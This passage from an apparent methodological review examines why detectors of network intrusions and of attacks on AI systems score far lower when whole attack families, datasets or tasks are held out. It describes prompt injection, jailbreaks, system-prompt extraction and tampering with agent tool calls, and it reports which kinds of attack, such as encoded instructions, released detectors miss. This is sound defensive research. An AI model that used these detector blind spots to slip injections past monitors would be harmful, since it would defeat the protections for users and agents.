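The detector catches 2,900 more attacks under the random split and raises 3,800 more false alarms. The F1 for attacks rises slightly because the extra catches just outweigh the extra false alarms, while the F1 for harmless flows falls slightly, so their average is unchanged. These counts assume that attacks make up the same share of both tests, which is only approximately true when whole recordings are moved between the training and test sets.

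The researchers attribute the higher recall to flows from the same recording appearing on both sides of the split. The extra false alarms may have the same cause. In the recordings of ARP spoofing, an attack in which one machine poses as another on a local network, 86% of the flows are attacks. A detector that has learned to recognise such a recording will flag most of its flows, including the harmless ones.

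The nearly equal macro-F1 scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers repeated each test on only three random choices of recordings, and with all features the score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, much larger than the 0.4-point difference between the scores.

Overall recall also averages over big differences between attacks. Using only behaviour features, LightGBM caught more than 99.9% of flows from denial-of-service attacks, network scans and SQL injection in recordings it hadn't trained on. It caught 93% of the password guessing, 89% of the attacks on a messaging protocol for small devices and only 36% of the ARP spoofing. Changing the recording barely affects detection of the most conspicuous attacks. But one machine launched nearly all of them, so the test can't show how well the detector would do against a different attacker.

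### Families missing from the training data

In the tests so far, the detector had usually trained on something like the attack it faced. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested detectors on families of attacks that were left out of their training data. Zaro used the same corrected release as Campos, deleted addresses, ports and timestamps, and then removed 384,774 flows that were exact duplicates or had conflicting labels. Six attack families were large enough to test: denial of service, distributed denial of service, port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks. Zaro trained each detector on harmless traffic and five of the families, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each family, with five random samples of the data.

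Zaro also set the alert threshold without using any attacks, at the score that only 1% of a separate set of harmless flows exceeded. The table gives the average share of attacks that each detector caught.

| Detector | Known families, random split | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer for tabular data | 99.9% | 22.8% |

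If the cause is the attack family, these columns show the scores on seen and unseen causes, and the inflation ranges from 24 to 77 points. The random split also hides the most useful comparison, which is how the detectors perform on new families. All four look equally good on known families, but the best catches more than three times as many attacks from new families as the worst.

Zaro then checked whether the random split explained the near-perfect scores on known families. This test trained the detectors, except the transformer, on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested them on the latest 30%. The random forest still caught 99.5% of the known attacks, XGBoost 99.8% and the convolutional network 96.2%, while the false alarm rate rose from 1% to about 1.5%. The detectors could therefore recognize later traffic from a familiar attack, at least within one recording session. On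 attacks from the held-out families, the random forest caught 70%, XGBoost 37% and the convolutional network 18%.

XGBoost's 40% is much lower than its F1 of 0.949 in Campos's test on the same release, and the duplicates probably explain much of the difference. Campos put port scans and infiltration into one class, which had 230,869 flows, or 46% of all the attacks. Zaro's cleaning left 7,695 port-scan flows and 36 infiltration flows. A score that counts every flow therefore depends heavily on thousands of repetitions of the same scan. Campos's class also contained three campaigns, so the detector could train on some of them before being tested on another. Zaro's average gives each family equal weight, which has its own weakness because web attacks, with only 32 test flows per run, count as much as denial of service, with 5,000.

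Zaro originally planned to make artificial new attacks by altering known ones, for instance by changing packet sizes and timing within limits an attacker could manage. The held-out families were only meant to check whether the altered attacks behaved like new ones, and the altered attacks did not. The detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them, even under the most effective realistic alterations Zaro tried. A slightly altered attack stays close to the original, so it is more like another attack with the same cause than one with a new cause.

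At a 1% false-positive rate, detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not close the gap either, even though every attack is equally new to them.

### Zero detections and a weighted F1 of 0.998

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* reports a smaller version of this test on the original CIC-IDS2017. LightGBM and a random forest were trained on every attack family except Infiltration, in which the traffic imitates ordinary web browsing, and Bot, in which an infected machine occasionally contacts its controller. The test set held 159 attack flows from these two families and 182,177 harmless flows.

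None of the detectors caught a single attack, but their weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size, was between 0.974 and 0.998. The scores were high because harmless flows make up 99.9% of the test. A detector that never raised an alert would score about 0.9987, slightly higher than any of the real detectors, which raised some false alarms.

The AUROC results are more mixed. LightGBM scored 0.755 with the usual flow features and 0.773 with extra features the researchers designed. The random forest scored 0.431 with the usual features, which is worse than chance. LightGBM therefore tended to score the new attacks higher than harmless traffic, but none of the attacks passed the alert threshold.

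The sample has only two Infiltration flows, too few to say much about that attack. A detector that catches half of all such flows would miss both a quarter of the time. There are 157 Bot flows, but Campos counts the botnet traffic in this dataset as a single campaign, so they amount to one example of a botnet. The result is still informative about that example, because the attack is not hard to recognise. Flood and colleagues found that a random forest trained on some Bot flows can separate Bot flows from harmless ones using one feature, with an F1 of 1.00.

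A larger test in the same work gave similar results. The researchers trained on a sample of the traffic from Monday to Thursday and tested on 100,000 flows from Friday, when the attacks were a distributed denial of service, port scans and the botnet. LightGBM caught 8% of attacks on Friday, down from 99.8% under cross-validation, and the random forest caught 28%. With the extra features, LightGBM caught 18% of the denial-of-service flows, 0.1% of the port scans and none of the 329 botnet flows.

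The threshold explains part of this collapse. LightGBM still ranked most attacks above most harmless flows on Friday, with an AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers replayed the day in order, they found stretches of the denial-of-service flood where the ranking was good but recall was below 1%. A threshold tuned on the training data did not help, because the detector gave the new attacks much lower scores than the old ones.

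Zaro's detectors may have done better on new families partly because they were allowed more false alarms. At the default threshold, LightGBM raised a false alarm on about 0.02% of Friday's harmless flows. Zaro's detectors were allowed 1%, which leaves room to catch attacks with middling scores. That is fifty times as many false alarms, which could be too many to handle on a busy network. The two experiments also used different data and models, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

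### An official test set with new attacks

NSL-KDD, a benchmark derived from a 1999 competition, has a training file of 125,973 connections and a separate test file of 22,544, which includes types of attack that the training file lacks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) used it as a stand-in for attacks that secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud machines, because no public dataset of such attacks exists.

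Six standard models reached between 99.6% and 99.9% accuracy when the training file was split at random, 70/30, but only 76.8% to 80.5% on the official test file. The false-positive rate there was only about 3%, so the losses came mostly from missed attacks. XGBoost, the best model, caught 68% of the attacks.

Chakravorty and Elsayed attribute the gap of 19 to 23 points solely to the difference between seen and new attacks, because they kept the rest of the procedure the same. Their breakdown of XGBoost's results by attack type makes this explanation doubtful.

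| Type of attack | In the training file | Share caught in the official test |
|---|---|---|
| neptune, satan, smurf | many records | 99–100% |
| guess_passwd | 53 records | 0% |
| warezmaster | 20 records | 24% |
| saint | none | 99% |
| mscan | none | 66% |
| apache2 | none | 59% |
| processtable | none | 32% |
| mailbomb, snmpguess, snmpgetattack | none | 0% |

The detector caught nearly all of the traffic from saint, a new attack, probably because saint is a scanning tool that behaves much like satan, which was common in training. But XGBoost missed all 1,231 test records of the password-guessing attack guess_passwd, even though that attack was in the training file. Those records make up 30% of the 4,119 attacks it missed, and they outnumber the 802 it missed from the new attacks mailbomb, snmpguess and snmpgetattack combined. Novelty explains part of the gap, and thin or unrepresentative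 training data explain another large part.

The two tests also use different records, so the official test file might simply be harder. The entropy study offers a check on this, because its copy of NSL-KDD has exactly 22,544 records, the size of the official test file. In five-fold cross-validation on those records alone, its LightGBM caught 98.9% of the attacks. Chakravorty and Elsayed's LightGBM, trained on the official training file, caught 67.7%. If the records are the same, they are easy for a detector trained on other records from the same file and much harder for one trained on the official training file, even though that file is more than five times as large.

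### Flaws in the datasets

Flaws in the datasets affect all of these results. Flood and colleagues examined seven popular datasets by hand, covering more than 65 kinds of attack, and found serious problems in every one. Some attacks targeted closed ports or secure services and had no effect, but were still labeled as successful. Others consisted of near-identical flows. In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service tool attacked the same web page, so the server's reply packets totaled within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of cases, a size that no harmless flow shared. A random forest with three simple features matched a much more elaborate neural network on this traffic, at 99.7% accuracy. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the 46.8 million usable rows in a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices are duplicates. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion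 Detection* (2026) notes that attacks and harmless traffic are unrealistically separated in time in CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018.

Holding out a whole attack does not protect a test against these faults. Flood and colleagues showed this by rerunning CADE, a method for detecting traffic unlike anything in its training data. The original CADE experiment trained on two attacks from CIC-IDS2018 and treated a third as new, but it kept the timestamps, which can reveal an attack here as they did in the IoT dataset. Flood and colleagues removed the timestamps and also tried a repaired version of the data. The table gives the F1 for each attack when it was held out.

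| Attack treated as new | Original data, with timestamps | Original data, without timestamps | Repaired data, without timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing over SSH | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Removing the timestamps cut the score for infiltration to nearly zero, and repairing the data raised it again to almost 1. For password guessing, the repair eliminated the little that remained of the score. The same method, with the same attacks held out, can therefore look excellent or useless depending on whether the timestamps are included and the data repaired. A single held-out score from one of these datasets is weak evidence unless someone has checked what the detector was using.

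## Does the same happen to detectors of attacks on AI systems?

Detectors of attacks on AI systems also get near-perfect scores under a random split, and most of them do worse when researchers hold out a whole source or type of attack. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the detector's recall. As with network data, part of the loss comes from how people assembled the datasets.

Attacks on AI systems consist mostly of text. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons, such as instructions for a weapon. *Prompt injection* is text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, call an injection direct when the attacker enters it as a user, and indirect when it is inside material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection is a particular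 danger for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as searching a mailbox or paying a bill. A detector can screen the user's prompt, a tool's output before the agent reads it, or the record of a whole session.

Siblings are common in this data because attackers and researchers both work from templates. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of jailbreaks that share one underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) caught 99.4% of malicious instructions. The researchers found no near-copies between the training and test text, but the same attack templates appear in both by design. The 99.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an attack built on a new template.

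### Holding out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two ways of testing on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract secrets and plain requests for harmful content. The harmless ones include business emails and everyday questions.

Fomin's detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a score as a weighted sum of a language model's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model turns text into. Fomin used those from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message.

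In five-fold cross-validation, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, trained the probe on the others and scored the held-out prompts. The pooled scores gave an AUROC of 0.912, which means the chance that a random attack scores below a random harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other models gave similar results.

| Model | Cross-validation | Each dataset held out |
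|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9.

Six of the datasets come with an official test set from the same source as the training data. The table compares the probe's accuracy on each test set with its accuracy on that dataset when it had trained only on the other datasets. The samples differ somewhat between the two columns.

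| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test set | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The mosscap dataset shows how a random split can help a probe. It consists of attempts to make a model reveal a password, and all 10,114 prompts follow the same system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives its model. Only a probe trained on mosscap can use traces of this system prompt in the activations to predict the label. The enron dataset contains only harmless emails, so its loss in accuracy comes entirely from false alarms, which rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

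The probe's good result on one held-out dataset did not carry over from one model to another. When InjecAgent, a dataset of injections planted in tool responses, was held out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in it on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment, found larger losses. The researchers trained similar probes on one malicious and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-back prompts from the same datasets. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts when tested on two unseen datasets of harmful requests, across seven language models. Fomin's probe, which was trained on many more kinds of attack, caught 91% of one of these datasets and 43% of the other.

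### What the probes learned

To find out how far the detector relied on particular datasets, Fomin trained a second probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites activations as a very long list of features, only a few of them active for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or computer code. The probe gives each feature j a weight w_j, and Fomin measured how well the weight survives when a dataset leaves the training data:

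retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (w_j without dataset i) / (w_j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all datasets included. Leaving out one dataset at a time lowers the weight to about 1.9 in most cases, but to 0.1 for one particular dataset. The feature's retention is 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all of its weight depended on that dataset. A negative retention means the feature switched from evidence of an attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

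Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. Six of the 14 were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so a check of that ratio alone would not have flagged them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the shortcuts' share of the top features rose from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

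Retention is a strict measure because it takes the worst case over 18 datasets. A feature's weight can also shrink without any loss of performance if a similar feature compensates for it. Something like this seems to have happened, since deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

In another test, a classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, against 5.6% for guessing. The activations therefore contain the information needed for a shortcut. But this doesn't show that the attack detector uses that information, because any two collections on different subjects are easy to tell apart.

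Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.5% of the original requests correctly but only 20.6% of the rewritten ones, flagging the rest as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 96.0%, so the probe was responding mostly to the form of the sentence. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

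Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, which aim to stop a model from relying on the source of its data.

| Remedy | Change in held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the model if a second network can guess the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
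| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give the two classes equal weight within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to recovering the loss. The second deleted the directions (weighted combinations of activations) that identify the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but cut it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points. Fomin concludes that the signals for dataset and for attack partly overlap.

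One would expect this from these datasets. An instruction planted in a tool's response identifies a prompt as coming from InjecAgent, and it also makes the prompt an attack. If the signal that identifies the dataset is the same one that identifies the attack, no method can remove the first and keep the second. More varied data, such as harmless tool responses in the same format, could separate them.

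### Datasets with one label

Fomin's design has two weaknesses that could distort the gap. Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two similar collections, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both. For the 11 datasets with one label, recognising the dataset is enough to label its prompts correctly, which makes the random split unusually easy. The 0.912 also mixes missed attacks with false alarms, because holding out a harmless dataset measures false alarms on a new kind of harmless text.

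The other weakness is the pooled AUROC, which ranks scores from different models together. In five-fold cross-validation, the five models are almost the same because they train on nearly identical mixtures. When whole datasets are held out, a different model scores each one, so the AUROC may compare a password attack scored by a model that never saw mosscap with an email scored by a model that never saw enron. A score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing from both models.

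Pooling can lower the result. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) studied the extreme case in which each test set is a single record. Removing a positive record leaves slightly fewer positives in training, so the model gives lower scores exactly when the test record is positive. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

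The share of malicious prompts in Fomin's training data shifts considerably, from about 41% when mosscap is held out to about 52% when a harmless dataset of 10,000 questions is held out. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should cancel most of the effect. Other differences in the scale of the scores remain, since the best alert threshold for a held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

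The usual alternative to pooling is to compute an AUROC within each test set and average the results. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that this removes the downward bias but can't work when a test set lacks one of the classes. Eleven of Fomin's test sets have only one class. For the six datasets with both classes, AUROCs range from 0.994 on safeguard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. The probe therefore ranks some new attacks badly even without pooling.

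Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately also avoids pooling, although the result depends on the threshold. Accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 25.4 points on the four mixed datasets with official test sets, so single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation. Fomin reports an average loss of 12.5 points for the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, and 41.1 points with BIPIA included. The 41.1 can't be the main detector's average, because none of its losses was that large. It got 63.1% of BIPIA right with BIPIA held out, so it lost at most 36.9 points there, and Fomin's largest loss on the other five is 22.2. The 41.1 may come from a different layer of the model, and so may the 12.5.

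Holding out one dataset at a time can also make the test too easy. The probe got 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench right when each dataset was held out alone, but only 44.6% when both were held out together. Fomin also found exact copies of prompts in more than one dataset, all of them harmless, so some held-out harmless prompts were also in the training data. The size of the 8.4-point gap is therefore uncertain in both directions, but the losses on individual datasets are hard to dismiss.

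### Withholding a type of attack

A new dataset differs from an old one in its authors, format and subject matter as well as its attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) keeps most of these fixed by generating all the data in one way. About 3,400 of its 5,441 prompts consist of a task, such as "summarise this", followed by a short document and an inserted instruction. The instruction is either malicious, such as revealing hidden instructions, or harmless, such as correcting a date. Both kinds appear inside the document and after it, so position doesn't reveal the label.

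Akhi trained DeBERTa-v3, a mid-sized language model widely used for classifying text. On a random tenth of the training data, held back for testing, it scored 100% on every run. It scored 75.5% on a separate test set, in which most of the attacks belonged to three types absent from training. Labeling every prompt in that set malicious would have scored 66.0%.

In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The prompts combine only 12 task templates with 48 documents, so each combination appears in about six prompts on average. The shared openings can't explain the perfect score alone, because harmless and malicious prompts begin in the same way. The attack lines repeated later in the prompts are more useful to a detector.

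The breakdown by type is more revealing than the overall accuracy. Akhi gives it for a second set of three runs, which averaged 75.3%.

| Type of attack | In training | Test prompts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction inside the document | yes | 190 | 100% |
| Instruction after the document | yes | 133 | 100% |
| Instruction split into two pieces | no | 180 | 88% |
| Instruction in another language | no | 8 | 75% |
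| Encoded or disguised instruction | no | 300 | 18% |

For the two known types, Akhi had also kept the test set's documents and attack lines out of the training data. The detector still caught all 323 of these attacks, so the random split's perfect score was about right for new wordings of familiar attacks, at least in this synthetic data. Across the three withheld types, recall was only about 45%. Overall accuracy was higher, at 75.5%, because most of the test prompts were harmless or of a known type.

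More training data and larger models did not help consistently, but adding a few examples of the tested attack types did. When Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on the remaining attacks of those types and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The gain held when the test attacks used different encodings and introductory phrases from the added examples, so it didn't come just from recognizing the templates.

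However, the addition also made the detector reject most harmless prompts that contained encoded instructions. In Akhi's tests, it passed 92% of these prompts before the addition and 9% afterwards. It had learned to treat encoded text as a sign of an attack, which was true of every encoded prompt in its training data. The same shortcut may explain part of the success of a detector released by ProtectAI, which caught all 300 encoded attacks in Akhi's test set but passed only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts. This shortcut would raise a detector's score on a test that contained only held-out attacks.

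Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, separated the effect of new attacks from the effect of new content. They studied attacks that try to extract a model's hidden context, using 83 attack templates and, for one set of tests, 212 system prompts. They set aside 30% of each and tested every combination of seen and unseen templates and prompts.

They compared several detectors. One uses the probabilities the language model assigned to the last 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of the input. Another adds the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the input and uses the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. If an attack has pushed the model towards disclosure, the sentence should become more likely. The AUROCs with Google's Gemma-4-E4B were as follows.

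| Test | Last 20 tokens | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Seen attacks, seen system prompts | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Seen attacks, new system prompts | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| New attacks, seen system prompts | 0.744 | 0.958 |
| New attacks, new system prompts | 0.733 | 0.953 |

New system prompts barely changed either detector's score, but new attack templates lowered the first detector's score by about 25 points and the second's by 2. A team that relied on the random split would have chosen the detector that does worse on new attacks. Across all 11 language models in the study, the first detector's AUROC on new attacks ranged from 0.557 to 0.903, and the second's from 0.946 to 0.994.

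A feature that responds to an attack's effect on the model seems to generalize better than one that responds to the attack's wording. Other detectors also generalize well, and one in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from held-out families.

### Tasks as shortcuts in agent traffic

Detectors that watch AI agents can pick up a different shortcut, the task the agent was doing. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on records of agent sessions from a benchmark called RAS-Eval. The benchmark's 80 tasks cover calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. The records include 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both.

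Zavrak tried two sets of features. The metadata are the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments that the agent passes to it. The content features summarise the meaning of the arguments and responses. Zavrak tested the same neural network on each set, using a random split and a split in which no task appeared in both training and test data.

| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, tasks kept apart |
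|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Each task tends to use its own set of tools, so a detector can identify the task from the tool names. If attacks are more common in some tasks than in others, the detector can use those names to predict attacks, but this fails on a new task. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change the content of messages and not the choice of tools, which explains why metadata alone did poorly on new tasks. The 0.640 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

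As on the power-grid data, the inflation depends on the model. XGBoost, using the content features, reached an AUROC of 0.975 when no task appeared in both the training and test data. Its inflation can therefore be at most 0.025, compared with 0.101 for the neural network. *DriftNet* (2026), which presents another detector for agent sessions, also keeps tasks apart, on the grounds that task templates are the main source of repetition in its data.

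Keeping tasks apart doesn't remove every shortcut. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight. Models differ in how they phrase a search or fill in a form, so a detector could raise its score by recognising glm-4-flash's style. Because that style is present in every task, it could inflate the 0.975 without widening the gap between the splits, like the timestamps in the IoT data.

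Zavrak tested for this by training a classifier to use metadata to pick out the glm-4-flash sessions among the harmless ones. It failed, with an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance. But the check did not cover the content features, which produced the high scores and are the most likely to reflect a model's style. Zavrak acknowledges this possibility and notes that there are too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions to test the detector on that model alone.

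Zavrak's combined dataset adds sessions from two other sources, one of which supplied only harmless sessions. XGBoost reached 0.986 on the combined dataset under a random split, but only 0.758 on one of the added sources by itself. Zavrak attributes part of the high score to cues that identify the source, a problem similar to the one in Fomin's single-label datasets.

The split by task doesn't test new kinds of attack either, because all three kinds of tampering appear in training. Even so, in one run the detector caught 87% of sessions where the attacker altered both sides of the exchange, but only 37% of those where the attacker altered just the arguments.

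### Trained on the test's own source

In the studies so far, the researchers chose the split themselves. People who download a finished detector can't do that, because its developers have already trained it. If the training data overlap with a public benchmark, a score on that benchmark may unintentionally be a seen-cause score.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured this leakage for PIGuard, a released detector of prompt injection. A 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai had judged PIGuard effective against indirect injection based on the BIPIA benchmark. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These were full emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks inserted.

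BIPIA divides its attack instructions into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, and none from the test half, so its developers respected the split. But the two halves come from the same generator, and the benchmark inserts them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard's data also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code, so the detector was trained on some of the harmless cases with their labels.

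Liu then tested PIGuard and 14 other detectors on the attacks in BIPIA's test half and on two sets of tool outputs from simulated agents. One set comes from AgentDojo, where agents handle tasks such as banking and travel. The other comes from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, with attacks that Liu planted in product names. The table shows the share of injections that four of the detectors caught when Liu set each threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs.

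| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all 15, a detector's rank on BIPIA was unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo.

PIGuard's 2.1% comes mainly from mistaking harmless outputs for attacks. At its standard threshold, it catches about 74% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. It gives its maximum score of 1.00 to a plain confirmation that a password has been updated. Bringing false alarms down to 1% requires a threshold so high that it also misses almost every attack. Its harmless training examples included little that looked like a tool's output.

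A grouped split doesn't prevent this kind of failure. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept all variants of each original prompt on the same side of the split. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on the held-out part but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security topics from other public collections.

Liu also tested whether PIGuard benefited from having seen the attack text itself. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those with a new one, so having seen the text didn't help in this unfamiliar setting. The small difference is probably noise, because only nine instructions were new, which means roughly 85 outputs.

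Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, supports the same explanation. Liu searched five of the public datasets in its training data and found no text from any of the three benchmarks or from InjecAgent. The datasets do contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses, so Horizon-Labs had trained on inputs of the right form. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs, and that benchmark scores mostly measure this resemblance. This is plausible, but two audited detectors are too few to show that it holds generally.

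Akhi's results contain a similar case. The deepset detector caught 98.3% of the attacks in a test on a public collection of human-written injections from the company deepset, but it had trained on another part of that collection. ProtectAI's two detectors and Akhi's own caught between 22% and 42% of the same attacks.

Audits like Liu's can only find part of the overlap. The search looked for exact copies, so it would miss paraphrases and attacks generated from the same template. PIGuard and Horizon-Labs were also the only detectors of the 15 whose developers had published enough data to search. Without such data, a poor score on new prompts could have several explanations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten released safety filters, reports a 57.2% fall in performance on prompts that did not come from public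 benchmarks. It suggests contaminated training data as a cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

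## Which attacks count as having the same cause?

A grouped split keeps related attacks together, so what its score measures depends on which attacks the team counts as related. In the running example, the 1,250 requests against the shop system might come from five runs of two scripts. They all exploit one vulnerability, which belongs to the same weakness class as the one in the forum program. Holding out one run tests whether the detector recognises another run against the same vulnerability, while holding out both database flaws tests whether it recognises a type of flaw it was not trained on. A team could accurately call either one a grouped split, but the second would probably give a much lower score.

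It helps to name the new case before choosing the group. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) does this for the UCR Archive, a collection of time-series datasets from outside security. It names the "relevant new case" for each dataset and checks whether the test set contains one. HouseTwenty raises a concern because its training and test cases come from one household's recording, while the relevant new case is another household.

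For attacks, the main candidates are these:

| Held out | What the test stands for | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign | Another run of a known attack | The script, the target and the attacker's machine |
| An exploit script | Someone else's attack on a known flaw | The vulnerable page, and anything every exploit must send to it |
| A vulnerability | A new flaw, possibly of a familiar type | Scripts adapted from other flaws, shared tools |
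| A weakness class | A new type of flaw | Tools, and what attackers do once they are in |
| An attack family | A new method or tool | The attacking machine and the recording set-up |
| A product | Software that the detector has never watched | Components that products share, all-purpose exploits |
| A source dataset | Another laboratory's network, attackers and labels | Records and tools that datasets have in common |
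| A later period | Whatever arrives after the cut-off | Old campaigns and families that are still running |

For AI agents, the group may instead be a task or a tool. No row is correct in general, because each is suited to a different question.

### Runs, scripts and CVE IDs

Holding out whole campaigns keeps records that are close together in time from being split between training and test data. That splitting caused most of the score inflation on the power-grid data. However, attacks produced by the same script can still appear in both sets. FKIE-CAD describes LID-DS-2019, a dataset of attacks on Linux programs, as having about 100 recordings of each attack, started at different times. If a team trained on 80 whole recordings of an attack and tested on the other 20, the detector would already have seen the same exploit 80 times.

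Holding out a script makes the test harder, because two people who write exploits for the same flaw may choose different commands, headers and tools. Their requests still have to reach the same vulnerable page. This split matches a defender's situation in the weeks after a flaw becomes public, when other attackers are writing their own exploits.

The next option is to group attacks by CVE ID. These IDs are public and someone else has already assigned them, but some attacks have none, because flooding a server with traffic or guessing passwords need not exploit any particular flaw in a product. Other attacks have several. Grimmer, Kaelble and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Report*, describe a scenario in LID-DS-2021, the successor to LID-DS-2019, in which the attacker scans a database server, may guess a password, uses CVE-2017-12635 to become an administrator and then uses CVE-2017-12636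 to run commands.

If a team treats those two CVE IDs as separate groups, the same recording belongs to both. The safe rule is to merge them, along with any other record that exploits either flaw. However, applying this rule to tools can merge too much. The scan in this scenario uses Nmap, which is so common that joining every attack that uses it could put much of a dataset into one group, with nothing left to hold out. The team has to judge which shared steps would help a detector. LID-DS-2021 makes this easier by labelling each step separately, so a team could group the exploits by vulnerability and the scans by tool.

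### Weakness classes in system calls

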